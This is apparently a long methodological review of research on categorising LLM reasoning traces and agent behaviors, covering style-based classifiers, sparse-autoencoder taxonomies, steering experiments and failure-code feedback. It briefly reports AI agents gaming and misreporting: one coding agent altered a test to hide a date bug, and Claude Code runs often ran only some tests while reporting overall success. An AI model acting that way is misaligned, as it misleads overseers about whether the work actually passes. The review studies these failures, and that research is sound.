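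If a classifier can still tell two models apart after their text has been paraphrased, translated or summarized, it isn't relying only on exact wording, but this doesn't show that the models use different methods. A paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and much of the original length. Paraphrases and translations can also preserve verbal tics. If one model writes "wait" where the other writes "hmm", a faithful Chinese translation would use a different expression for each, and a classifier could tell the models apart as easily as before. A summary is more likely to drop such words, but it may still reflect differences in content, such as one model's habit of adding warnings to its answers.

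For reasoning traces, a stricter control would replace each step with a plain statement of what it accomplishes. The passages from A and B would both become "Multiplies 17 by 24 again and gets 408." An annotator model would then apply the codebook to these statements, and a new classifier would predict the author. For A and B, its accuracy should fall to 50%.

Several of LOT's findings would probably still appear in a plain account of each model's steps. The account would still include Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning writing Python functions to solve mathematics problems. It would also include the repetition that Chen and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen3 models, which tend to re-evaluate the same information, for example by stating over and over that the field inside a conductor is zero. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's constant checks of its answer format would remain too, though some people would call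 this habit style and others would call it behavior.

That last habit also shows that a high score may depend very little on the taxonomy. Given just three example pairs from Phi-4-reasoning-plus and AceReason on a code benchmark, and no list of features, Llama told their traces apart 95% of the time, compared with 99% for LOT. Three examples rarely worked this well for other models, so Phi-4 was presumably just easy to recognize.

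The rewriting model might tidy up a confused trace or omit a failed attempt, so a person would have to compare a sample of its rewrites with the originals. An easier test is to swap "wait" and "hmm" in the existing traces and label them again. Any label that changes depended on the word. ReasonOps would presumably do badly on this test.

### Predicting success within a problem

The other common test is whether the labels predict which answers are correct. Style should be less useful for this prediction. If one model attempts the same problem five times and succeeds twice, all five attempts will have mostly the same style, so something else must distinguish the successes from the failures.

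Lee, Queen and Zou measured how often their classifier ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one for the same problem, and averaged the result over problems. This prevents the classifier from scoring well just by recognizing which problems are easier. The table gives the results for classifiers trained on six benchmarks together. For the third row, the model that wrote the trace reread its own reasoning and gave a verdict.

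| Information used | All six benchmarks | AIME only |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Share of Backtracking segments | 0.594 | 0.621 |
| The author model's own verdict | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| Number of segments starting with "wait" | 0.600 | 0.679 |
| Operators and opening phrases | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Sequence of operators only | 0.701 | 0.801 |

The last row is the best evidence for the operators. A small neural network given only the sequence of labels did as well as a classifier that also had the phrases, and much better than the models' own verdicts, which were barely better than guessing. Still, a simple count of "wait" scores halfway between guessing (0.5) and the full result (0.7).

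The comparison within each problem pools traces from all 12 models, so a classifier can still use which model wrote each trace. Suppose strong model A gets four of five attempts right and weak model B gets one of five right. Together they have five correct and five incorrect traces, which makes 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. A classifier that recognizes each model by its style and always prefers A would pick the correct trace in 16 of the 17 pairs that compare A with B.

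- In 16 pairs, the correct trace is from A and the incorrect one from B, so the classifier is right.
- In one pair, it is the other way round, and the classifier is wrong.
- In the remaining eight pairs, both traces have the same author. These are ties, which count as half.

The score is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80, which is higher than the 0.701 that Lee, Queen and Zou report, even though the classifier has learned nothing about any particular attempt.

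There are signs that something like this contributes to their result. Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge that operator frequencies partly capture patterns specific to one model, which do not fully carry over to others. The sequence of operators in the first tenth of a trace also reaches 0.605, about the same as counting every "wait" in the whole trace. By then the model has often barely started on the problem, but its style may already be recognizable. A promising or unpromising start could also explain the early score. They collected up to five attempts per model on each problem, so they could separate the two explanations by comparing attempts only within the same model.

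Chen and colleagues' analysis of correctness has the opposite gap. On GPQA, Qwen3-0.6B is more often wrong when it applies scientific principles inconsistently or evaluates the same information redundantly, and more often right when it checks whether a method is applicable. Differences in style between models can't explain this pattern, because one model wrote all the traces. Differences between questions could, because a hard question may cause both the flawed reasoning and the wrong answer.

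In the ReasonOps data, the link between a trace's mix of operators and its correctness depends on problem difficulty. Lee, Queen and Zou compared the share of each trace made up of "committal" operators, such as Inferring, with the share made up of "reflective" ones, such as Backtracking. On easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, the committal share was larger by 44.2 points in correct traces but by only 7.5 points in incorrect ones. The difference between the two shares alone predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.76. On hard problems, which fewer than a third solved, the committal share was larger by 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 points in incorrect ones, and the AUC was 0.48, no better than chance.

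Lee, Queen and Zou conclude that reflection may harm performance on easy problems and that Hypothesizing in particular may help on hard ones. For the easy problems, it seems at least as likely that a model expresses doubt because it is stuck on a problem it can't solve, rather than failing because of the doubt.

### Forecasting failure halfway through

Lu and colleagues tested whether AutoTraceGT's codebooks help predict whether an agent will fail. They used runs from Tau-Bench (simulated customer service), Go-Browse (web browsing) and SWE-agent (software repair). An annotator model saw only the first half of each run and recorded which categories and related pairs of categories occurred. A classifier then predicted the outcome. To avoid leaking the answers, Lu and colleagues built the codebooks only from training runs and tested them on other runs.

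About 92% of the SWE-agent runs fail, so a program that always predicts failure would be right 92% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a program and 1 for perfect predictions. They compared AutoTraceGT's codebook with a much simpler one, which they made by showing a model some example traces and asking it to name behavior categories. These are the results with GPT-5-mini.

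| Basis for the prediction | Tau-Bench | Go-Browse | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini predicts directly from examples | 0.061 | 0.291 | 0.222 |
| Simple few-shot codebook | 0.257 | 0.370 | 0.272 |
| AutoTraceGT codebook | 0.151 | 0.374 | 0.350 |
| Both codebooks | 0.306 | 0.425 | 0.318 |
| Ten embedding clusters | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.305 |

The simple codebook did better on Tau-Bench with all four models that Lu and colleagues tried, and on Go-Browse with GPT-4.1-mini. AutoTraceGT's codebook did better in the other seven of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by very little. Using both codebooks together beat the simple one alone in eleven of the twelve, so AutoTraceGT seems to capture something that the simple method misses. But running the full grounded-theory procedure without first trying the simple codebook is hard to justify if the only aim is to predict failures.

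A codebook isn't always necessary either. With GPT-5, direct prediction on SWE-agent scored 0.351, against 0.326 for AutoTraceGT's codebook.

The clusters in the last row are a bigger problem for treating prediction as evidence of meaning. They have no names or definitions. A program embedded the first half of each run and sorted the runs into ten clusters. Yet on Tau-Bench, these clusters predicted failure better than either codebook alone. They may well reflect what the customer wanted, and some requests are harder than others. A codebook category could predict failure for the same reason if it tends to apply to difficult requests.

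Lu and colleagues compare runs across different tasks, so their scores don't exclude this possibility. They also split the data by run. If the collection contains several attempts at one task, some may be in the training set and others in the test set, which would make a difficult task easier to recognize.

### Measuring actions apart from wording

With agents, researchers can at least compare actions across runs, regardless of what the agents wrote about them. Lu and colleagues used a regression to identify behaviors associated with failure (positive coefficients) or success (negative coefficients). On Go-Browse, clicking a visible page element was associated with success (−2.59), but clicking and then ending the task without verification was associated with failure (+3.28). On SWE-agent, agents succeeded more often when they built a minimal example of the bug after surveying the code (−1.82)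 and failed more often when they resorted to a sweeping workaround (+4.10).

These coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression, and they don't establish causes. But they concern clicks, tests and edits, so a model couldn't change its score just by writing "hmm" instead of "wait".

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tried to separate actions from wording systematically. Their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), starts from 345,667 published agent runs, from which they drew a sample of 27,803 runs by 80 models. They computed two sets of features for each run:

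- **Functional features (211):** The model GPT-OSS-120B picked up to three short quotations from each step and assigned them categories from Act-ONOMY, the taxonomy of agent actions. A program then calculated, for example, what share of the quotations were planning and how often evaluation led to planning.
- **Linguistic features (107):** A program removed code, file paths and similar material, then counted words in categories such as pronouns, negations and positive emotion.

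Act-ONOMY existed beforehand, so its categories are fixed for this study. A-B-D is useful here as a test of the separation, and other researchers could apply that test to an induced codebook.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the features for the task and for the software around the model. They then kept a feature only if a model showed it reliably across runs of the same task, if differences between models carried over to other tasks, and if those differences accounted for at least a tenth of the remaining variation. This left 31 functional and 48 linguistic features.

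That is 15% of the functional features and 45% of the linguistic ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of wording in distinguishing models, because most of the functional features describe particular combinations, such as one category following another, and many of these are rare. Of the 12 features that measure only how common or varied the behaviors are, seven passed. Still, the most distinctive feature was how often a model writes "we". Differences between models accounted for 49% of its variation, compared with 36% for the best functional feature.

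Zhao and colleagues then condensed the surviving features into six factors and correlated each with task success across models. The functional factor "planful" had a correlation of 0.38. None of the four linguistic factors correlated positively with success, and "responsible", which mostly reflects polite and collaborative language such as "we" and "please", had a correlation of −0.31. The features that best identify a model are therefore not necessarily the ones that correlate with success, so a high identification score is weak evidence that a category matters for solving problems.

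Zhao and colleagues go further and say that planfulness directly aids success. A correlation across models can't show that, because newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42) and are also generally more capable for many other reasons.

The two sets of features also don't fully separate actions from wording. An agent counts as planful if it states its next move at almost every step, so an agent that plans just as carefully without writing it down gets a low score. The same would happen if a log omitted a model's private reasoning, which may partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scores below average on this factor.

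The labels are also noisy. On 56 steps that a person also coded, GPT-OSS-120B and the person agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the main component of the other functional factor. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps, and the person found it in 11. The model may be responding to phrases such as "next, I will". If so, its labels still partly reflect the style that Zhao and colleagues tried to set aside.

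Features taken directly from the tool calls would avoid this. For the coding agent that altered a test to hide its date bug, a program could record "edits a test file after a failed test" whether the agent wrote "wait", "hmm" or nothing at all. Someone would still have to look at the edit to tell tampering from an honest correction.

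## Categories found in model activations

If a model's weights are public, researchers can also avoid the problem of wording by recording the model's activations as it writes and grouping sentences by those activations instead of by their text. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues did this for nine reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. A language model read the sentences only after they were grouped, to name the groups and grade the result. The researchers then used the categories to steer models that had no reasoning training, which is a more demanding test than asking a judge whether the labels look right.

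### From activations to categories

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector for the token, called an activation, which has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The activation carries information about the token and the text before it, but its individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks activations down into reusable parts, called features. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation $x$ and keeps only the $k$ strongest. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those:

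$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings the copy $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Since the autoencoder can use only $k$ features for each activation, it learns the features that explain the most variation.

Autoencoders for language models often have many thousands of features. Venhoff and colleagues allow only 5 to 50, with three active at a time, so that each feature works much like a cluster. They build a taxonomy as follows:

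1. The reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. This produces 430,122 sentences.
2. A program averages the activations of all the tokens in each sentence, separately for six layers of the model.
3. For each layer, the researchers train autoencoders with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 features, which makes 60 candidate taxonomies per model.
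4. For each feature, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the 100 sentences that activate it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. It then writes a title and a description.

For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (ORZ-7B), a model trained with reinforcement learning, the selected taxonomy has ten categories. Most are ordinary parts of a worked answer, such as "Listing Given Data", "Recalling Standard Equations" and "Conclusion Statements". The taxonomy also makes a useful distinction between sentences that announce a calculation, such as "Now, perform the multiplication:" (in "Performing Calculation Steps"), and the arithmetic itself (in "Calculation Steps").

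Other categories reflect topic or format. "Outline Headings" describes layout, and "Issue Spotting" covers legal claims and defenses. Seven of the nine taxonomies have a category for legal reasoning, presumably because MMLU-Pro contains law questions. Applying a rule to facts is arguably a distinct kind of reasoning, but a benchmark without law questions would probably not have produced the category.

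None of the four ORZ taxonomies has a category for checking one's own work, although the models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models may rarely check their work in words, or the checks may be spread across other clusters. A fixed list that included verification would have shown how often it happened.

### Grading the taxonomies

Venhoff and colleagues grade each candidate set of categories on three measures, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For consistency, the judge reads a category's description and picks out the sentences in a mixed set that belong to it. For completeness, it rates from 0 to 10 how well sentences fit their assigned categories. For independence, it compares pairs of descriptions, and the score is the share it rates as more different than alike.

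The average of these scores rises with the number of categories, but the gains level off at about 10 to 20. Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that 10 to 20 categories are enough to represent the main reasoning mechanisms well. For some models the gains level off earlier, and the selected taxonomies have 5, 10 or 15 categories. The language model names the clusters, and its grades also influence which layer and how many categories the researchers choose.

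Venhoff and colleagues chose the independence score after first comparing the decoder's vectors for different features, which should point in different directions if the features are independent. The cosine similarities were close to 1.0, so the vectors were nearly parallel. This also matters for their test of repeated runs, which uses cosine similarity too. Small differences in direction can still separate sentences, but the evidence that the categories are distinct comes from their written descriptions, not from the activations.

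The naming prompt tells o4-mini to state what each category excludes, which makes distinct descriptions likely. The prompt can also include five example categories. The descriptions for all nine models repeatedly exclude planning, uncertainty, hypotheses, assumptions and recalled definitions, which are probably the five examples. If so, o4-mini had a list of reasoning types in its prompt when it described the clusters, even though the clustering itself used no predefined categories.

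People agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini's grades, with kappas or correlations of about 0.45 to 0.52. Agreement was much higher for well-defined categories. To check the names as well, one person wrote labels for 15 ORZ-7B clusters from the example sentences, without seeing o4-mini's versions. Eight matched exactly and six partly, which is the basis for the reported agreement on 14 of 15. (These clusters came from a different run than the ten categories above.)

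In one partial match, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues say the person tended to describe the subject matter and o4-mini the higher-level mechanism. That may be true, but they instructed o4-mini to find a cognitive function, so it would presumably have named one even for a cluster of sentences about physics.

### Steering the base model

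To test whether the categories play any part in solving problems, which grades and names can't show, Venhoff and colleagues paired each reasoning model with its base model, the version before any training in reasoning. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning. Another four were distilled, or trained to imitate traces written by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

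For each category, the researchers trained a vector to add to the base model's activations. They found the positions in a reasoning model's traces where the base model would have written a different token, and used the autoencoder to assign each position a category. They then adjusted the vectors to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token at those positions.

The resulting hybrid writes new answers one token at a time. When the base and reasoning models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the category whose feature is strongest in the reasoning model's activation. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by a small network, and the base model writes the token.

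The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

The table shows the results on MATH500 for three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
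| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The reported average for distilled models is 11%, but the published results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%.

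Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms that its base model already has, while distillation also adds new ones.

Four control experiments with ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B support part of this. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both models. Choosing a random category at each position reduced recovery to between 20 and 28%. Using random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, as did leaving only the strength setting intact. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for ORZ-32B and nothing for ORZ-1.5B. The hybrid's success therefore depends on the trained vectors and on applying the right one.

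### What the recovery figures leave open

This is good evidence that the base models can do much of the reasoning themselves, but weaker evidence for these particular categories. The random-category control applies vectors to positions they were not trained for, which would hurt performance under almost any categorization. A better control would group the positions another way, such as by the four fixed behaviors or by the sentence's first word, and train new vectors for those groups. If the hybrid then recovered 70% of the gap, the induced categories would explain little of the improvement.

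The autoencoder learned from activations averaged over whole sentences, and o4-mini named its features from whole sentences. During steering, however, the autoencoder takes the activation of a single token as input, so a feature may not mean the same thing in both halves of the study.

Category names sometimes explain little of what a steered model does. In one worked example, the hybrid built from ORZ-32B was asked to find the largest possible value of a sum and first got 1. It wrote that "this seems to be an underestimation", tried specific values and found the correct answer, 17. The vectors that steered it belonged to six categories, including "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition", but none of the six is about checking. Either the base model checks its work once something gets it to work step by step, or one of the vectors does more than its name suggests.

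The 76% average also combines different results for small and large models. On MATH500 and a second set of problems from the same source, the two smaller ORZ models recovered 83 to 107% of the gap, while ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B recovered 49 to 60%. Up to half of the larger models' improvement on harder mathematics is therefore still unexplained.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step but gave the base models and hybrids only the question, because they wanted any reasoning to come from the vectors. Giving a base model the same instruction would show how much of the gap the instruction closes.

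Style could also explain the contrast between the two kinds of training. Distilled models imitate DeepSeek-R1's chatty style, and their base models are less likely to write phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem", so many of the disagreements could be about wording. In the hybrid for R1-Distill-14B, 82% of the steered positions on MATH500 fell under "Problem Restatement" and 17% under "Metacognitive Markers", which covers phrases such as "Hmm" and "Let me think". Steering a model to restate the problem is unlikely to make it much better at mathematics.

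Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could reflect limits of their vectors rather than new mechanisms. They argue that the categories can't be the cause because the taxonomies are of similar quality for both kinds of model. But they rescaled the grades within each model before comparing configurations, so those grades can't be used to compare taxonomy quality between models.

### Wording inside the activations

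Clustering activations doesn't solve the problem of style, because activations encode style too. A model can't continue a sentence without representing how that sentence has been worded so far.

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what an autoencoder's features reveal about a reasoning step. Their autoencoder reads the step and the text before it, compresses what is new in the step into a few active features, and generates a reconstruction of the step. They trained simple classifiers on the features. One test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the version of the autoencoder based on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

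| Property of the step | Baseline | From the features |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (accuracy) | 70.5% | 78.6% |
| Length (error) | 28.0 | 2.1 |
| First token (perplexity) | 61.0 | 4.1 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for the classifier to choose from. The features narrow the first token down to about four candidates and predict the length almost exactly, but they improve predictions of correctness by only eight points. This autoencoder has to reproduce the text, so it was bound to store wording, and the comparison doesn't apply directly to Venhoff and colleagues' version. The comparison does show that the same features can encode both substance and wording.

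The taxonomies of Venhoff and colleagues show clear signs of grouping sentences by wording. For the distilled 1.5B model, "Reevaluation Signals" has "Wait, but wait." as its top example, and "Metacognitive Self-Prompts" consists of "let me" phrases, with a description that explicitly excludes the recall, calculation or check that follows. This taxonomy comes from layer 4 of 28, and early layers typically deal more with individual words. The naming prompt adds to the problem, because o4-mini is told to identify "common linguistic patterns" as well as function, and to mention phrases that recur in the examples. GPT-4.1-mini is told to judge a sentence's function, but a description full of typical phrases makes it easy to match words instead.

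*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ambiguity with a larger autoencoder of 2,048 features, trained on activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B taken at the break after each step. GPT-5 labeled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and the features most active in reflection steps lay close to those most active in backtracking steps. Strengthening the reflection direction raised the number of reflection steps on AIME problems from 90.5 to as many as 166.9, and weakening it lowered the number to as few as 58.6.

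Their main candidate for a new behavior is confidence. They searched for features that made the model's next-token predictions more certain, then used those features to steer the model. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy dropped by one question in 30. Numbers and calculation replaced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" at the start of steps.

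The model may have stopped writing words that express doubt without becoming more confident in its answers, and GPT-5's labels could depend on the same words. "Discovery" also overstates the result, because the researchers chose certainty as the target before they searched for features that produced it.

### The cue-word test

A feature that detects the word "wait" and a feature that detects doubt are usually active in the same traces. Ma, Liang and colleagues separate them by putting words like "wait" into text that contains no reasoning (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026).

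One study used published autoencoders that have between 16,384 and 65,536 features. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, it selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. It then identified the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into 64-token passages of web text, usually three at a time. A feature that represents reasoning should hardly activate on these passages, because adding a few tokens to web text doesn't make it reasoning.

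In the main experiments, between 45 and 90% of the features reacted, depending on the combination. This count includes weak effects, with a Cohen's d as low as 0.2. Between 23 and 66% of the features showed a large effect, with a d of at least 0.8. In Gemma-2-2B, an older and smaller model, 43 to 56% of the features reacted, but only 1 or 2% did so strongly.

Features that didn't react went on to a second test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature was detecting, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments, none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

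One of the 248 features was active when a model worked out how many of her seven stickers Jane has left after giving four away. It was also active in a passage about stocking a break room with coffee, written in the same "I first ... Next, I" pattern. It was not active on Gemini's rewrite of the sticker problem, which kept the subtraction but used plain statements.

The first test is more informative than the second. In the second, a capable model that can keep revising its attempts will probably find counterexamples to almost any feature. Some of its "non-reasoning" passages also describe plans, which a less strict reader might count as reasoning. Running the same search on a feature with a known meaning, such as one for French text, would show how often the search rejects a good feature. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which would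 pass the tests alone.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why single features might favor cue words. Suppose a cue has strength 1 in an activation. The reasoning behind it also has a total strength of 1, but varies so much from case to case that this strength is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. One common type of sparse autoencoder uses a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from every component and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 and nearly all of the reasoning is lost. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the strongest features, the type Venhoff and colleagues use.

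The proof assumes an idealized autoencoder, and the experiments cover a different design. Ma and colleagues tested very large sets of features on single tokens and selected features because they separate reasoning from other text. Venhoff and colleagues use 5 to 15 features, average over whole sentences and don't select features this way. Averaging should weaken the influence of one word in a long sentence, although later tokens can also carry traces of it. It makes little difference in a sentence like "Wait, but wait.", where the cue is the entire sentence.

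A researcher could easily adapt the same test to the small autoencoders by deleting "Wait, but" from sentences in "Reevaluation Signals", adding it to sentences that only perform arithmetic, and checking which sentences change category. Sentences in "Numeric Computation" share numbers and operations rather than an opening phrase, so they would probably keep their category much more often than sentences in "Reevaluation Signals".

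## What happens when the categories are put to use

Another way to test a category is to give its description to a model, as an instruction about how to reason or as feedback on a failed attempt, and measure whether the model then solves more problems. Venhoff and colleagues steered models through their activations, but most of the experiments below change only the text a model reads, so they also work with models whose weights are private.

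### Instructions and second attempts

For the CoT Encyclopedia, Lee, Kim and colleagues calculated how often responses with each reasoning pattern were correct. Responses with patterns such as "top-down", "broad" and "immediate" were most often correct on the problem-solving benchmarks. The researchers then repeated the questions that their three models had answered incorrectly, with a prompt that required a specific strategy. The prompt had one paragraph for each of the six categories. In the paragraph for "top-down", for example, they told the model to form a high-level understanding of the task and then break it down.

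Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 72.7% to 79.1% when the patterns with the best record on each benchmark were used, a gain of about 13 of its 198 questions. These totals include the answers that were already correct.

Retrying only the wrong answers can raise a score even if the instruction does nothing. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 questions and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. It will get about 80 right on the first attempt. If it retries the 20 or so it got wrong, without the instruction, it will solve about 10 of them, and the total will rise to about 90. About 20 of its first 80 correct answers were lucky, but it never retries those, so they can't turn into mistakes.

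Lee, Kim and colleagues therefore needed controls. A retry without instructions measures the effect of a second attempt alone, and random patterns measure the effect of prescribing any strategy. Unfavorable patterns, which have the worse record, test whether it matters if the advice favors better or worse patterns. The table gives the share of initially wrong or unsafe responses that each kind of prompt corrected, as a range across five benchmarks.

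| Instruction | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1–46.7% |
| Unfavorable patterns | 11.5–37.8% |
| Random patterns | 12.5–46.8% |
| Best patterns for the benchmark | 14.3–64.2% |
| Predicted best patterns for each question | 17.5–68.5% |

Random patterns did about as well as no instruction, and favorable ones did better, so the content of the advice seems to matter. The effect varies a lot in size, and on the benchmark where the best patterns corrected only 14.3%, they can't have beaten random ones by more than 1.8 points. If 72.7% is the GPQA score before any second attempt, part of the 6.4-point gain comes from the retry.

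The effect was largest on the two safety benchmarks, where the patterns include "benevolent" versus "malicious". Telling a model to be benevolent comes close to telling it what result the researchers want. One of these benchmarks, XSTest, was designed to expose exaggerated caution. But Lee, Kim and colleagues scored it by the share of responses that a safety classifier labeled safe, so a model that refused every request would presumably score very well.

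The example prompt from Lee, Kim and colleagues includes labels but also instructions to check at each step whether the approach works and to break the task into parts. These are verification and subgoal setting, two of the four fixed behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues. A prompt built from those four behaviors might have worked just as well, but Lee, Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested strategies that researchers had named. Models that chose their own strategy did no better than models told to use a particular one. An "oracle" that always picked the best strategy for each problem would have done much better, which fits the advantage of question-specific patterns in the table. But the oracle gets one attempt per strategy, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so part of its lead again comes from having more attempts.

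### Editing the reasoning itself

Chen and colleagues, who developed LOT, first checked whether reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning. They asked each model to begin its reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so on more than half of the GPQA questions, and only slightly more than half. QwQ-32B, one of the models that Lee, Kim and colleagues had steered by prompt, tended to start its final answer with the sentence instead. A model might ignore a request for an odd sentence and still adopt a requested strategy, but the result is a good reason to label the traces produced after steering and check whether the requested pattern became more common. Lee, Kim and colleagues don't report such a check.

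Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning instead. They started with the features that distinguish each small Qwen3 model from Qwen3-32B, the largest in their comparison. For each feature $c$, they calculated an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid c)\,/\,P(\text{wrong}\mid c)}{P(\text{correct}\mid \text{no }c)\,/\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{no }c)}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, checking a solution against the given answer options had an odds ratio of 2.78. If half of its traces without this check were correct, about 74% of those with it would be. The small model then revised its own trace in four steps:

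1. It summarized the trace paragraph by paragraph as a numbered list.
2. It added or removed steps. The prompt listed behaviors with an odds ratio above 1 as ways to improve the chance of a correct answer and told the model to avoid those below 1.
3. It expanded the edited list back into a full reasoning trace.
4. It answered the question with the new trace as its reasoning.

Accuracy on GPQA, averaged over 10 runs, rose by 3.3 to 5.7% for the 0.6B, 4B and 8B models. As a control, Chen and colleagues expanded the summaries without editing them, and the edited traces did significantly better than the unedited ones. The edited traces also beat the control for Qwen3-1.7B, but summarizing lowered that model's accuracy so much that they still did worse than the original traces.

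The control rules out summarizing and rewriting as the cause of the gain, but the editing step also gives the model another chance to think about the problem. In a fairer control, the model would have been asked to improve the summary with no behaviors named, or with the four fixed ones. Some of the advice is also hard to distinguish from "don't make mistakes". For example, one feature linked to wrong answers is applying scientific principles inconsistently, and any model that could avoid this on request would probably improve.

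The prompt's recommendations were based on the odds ratios, which don't always favor the larger model's habits, so Chen and colleagues aren't strictly accurate when they describe the experiment as aligning small models with the reasoning style of the largest. For example, Qwen3-32B writes out molecular structures more often than Qwen3-8B, the most striking behavior LOT found, but doing so goes with wrong answers in both models. Under this method, the prompt would therefore advise Qwen3-8B to avoid it.

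### Failure codes as feedback

Cemri and colleagues tested AdaMAST's induced failure codes with AdaEvolve, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent system's code and keeps promising versions for further changes. The model received free-form reflection on what had gone wrong in one condition, and in the other the failure codes that applied to the failed traces, along with supporting quotations. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting systems.

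| Benchmark | Problems | Searches per method | Free-form reflection | Induced codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 655 | 1 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 40 | 2 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 4 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 30 | 5 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

The gains range from 3.5 to 7.5 points. On TheoremQA, the induced codes did better with all four seeds, but with three of them the difference was a single problem. OlympiadBench has many more problems, 655, which is enough to measure precisely how good the two finished systems are. But each method had only one search, and one lucky rewrite can set the course of a search, so the results don't show how reliably either kind of feedback leads to a system that good. The free-form search also ended after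 26 rounds, while the one with induced codes ran for 97.

Still, all five differences are in the same direction. In a replication with Gemini 3 Flash, the induced codes were ahead on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.6 points on DROP. Coded feedback probably helps this kind of search, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

OlympiadBench is also the only one of the five with a third search, which used MAST, the fixed list of 14 failure modes. That search reached 89.5%, so using a list written for other systems gave 1.6 of the 4.0 points.

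Cemri and colleagues also gave the codes to coding agents while they worked. The agents paused at checkpoints, such as before submitting a solution, and looked for the listed failures in their recent steps. The test used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, in which an agent has to repair real software.

| Feedback at checkpoints | SWE-agent with GPT-5, one seed | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, three seeds |
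|---|---|---|
| No added feedback | 25 of 50 | 96 of 150 |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 | Not tested |
| Fixed MAST list | 34 of 50 | 101 of 150 |
| Induced codes | 35 of 50 | 106 of 150 |

On SWE-agent, the induced codes beat the fixed list by one task and free-text reflection by five. Even the five-task lead is weak evidence. If two equally good methods had different results on only five tasks, one or the other would win all five about 6% of the time, and a lead that large would be more likely if they differed on more tasks. The advantage over no feedback is much more convincing, but the fixed list provides most of the same improvement.

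On Claude Code, the fixed list achieved half of the total gain. The induced codes mainly helped the agent solve tasks more reliably. Every task the agent solved on all three seeds with these codes was one it also solved at least once without added feedback.

Naming the most common failure, which was running only some of the tests and reporting overall success, didn't prevent it. GPT-5 labeled the Claude Code runs from one seed without knowing which feedback each had received, and it found this failure in 21 runs without feedback, 17 with the fixed list and 23 with the induced codes. If the induced codes work by naming specific failures, this one should have become rarer with them.

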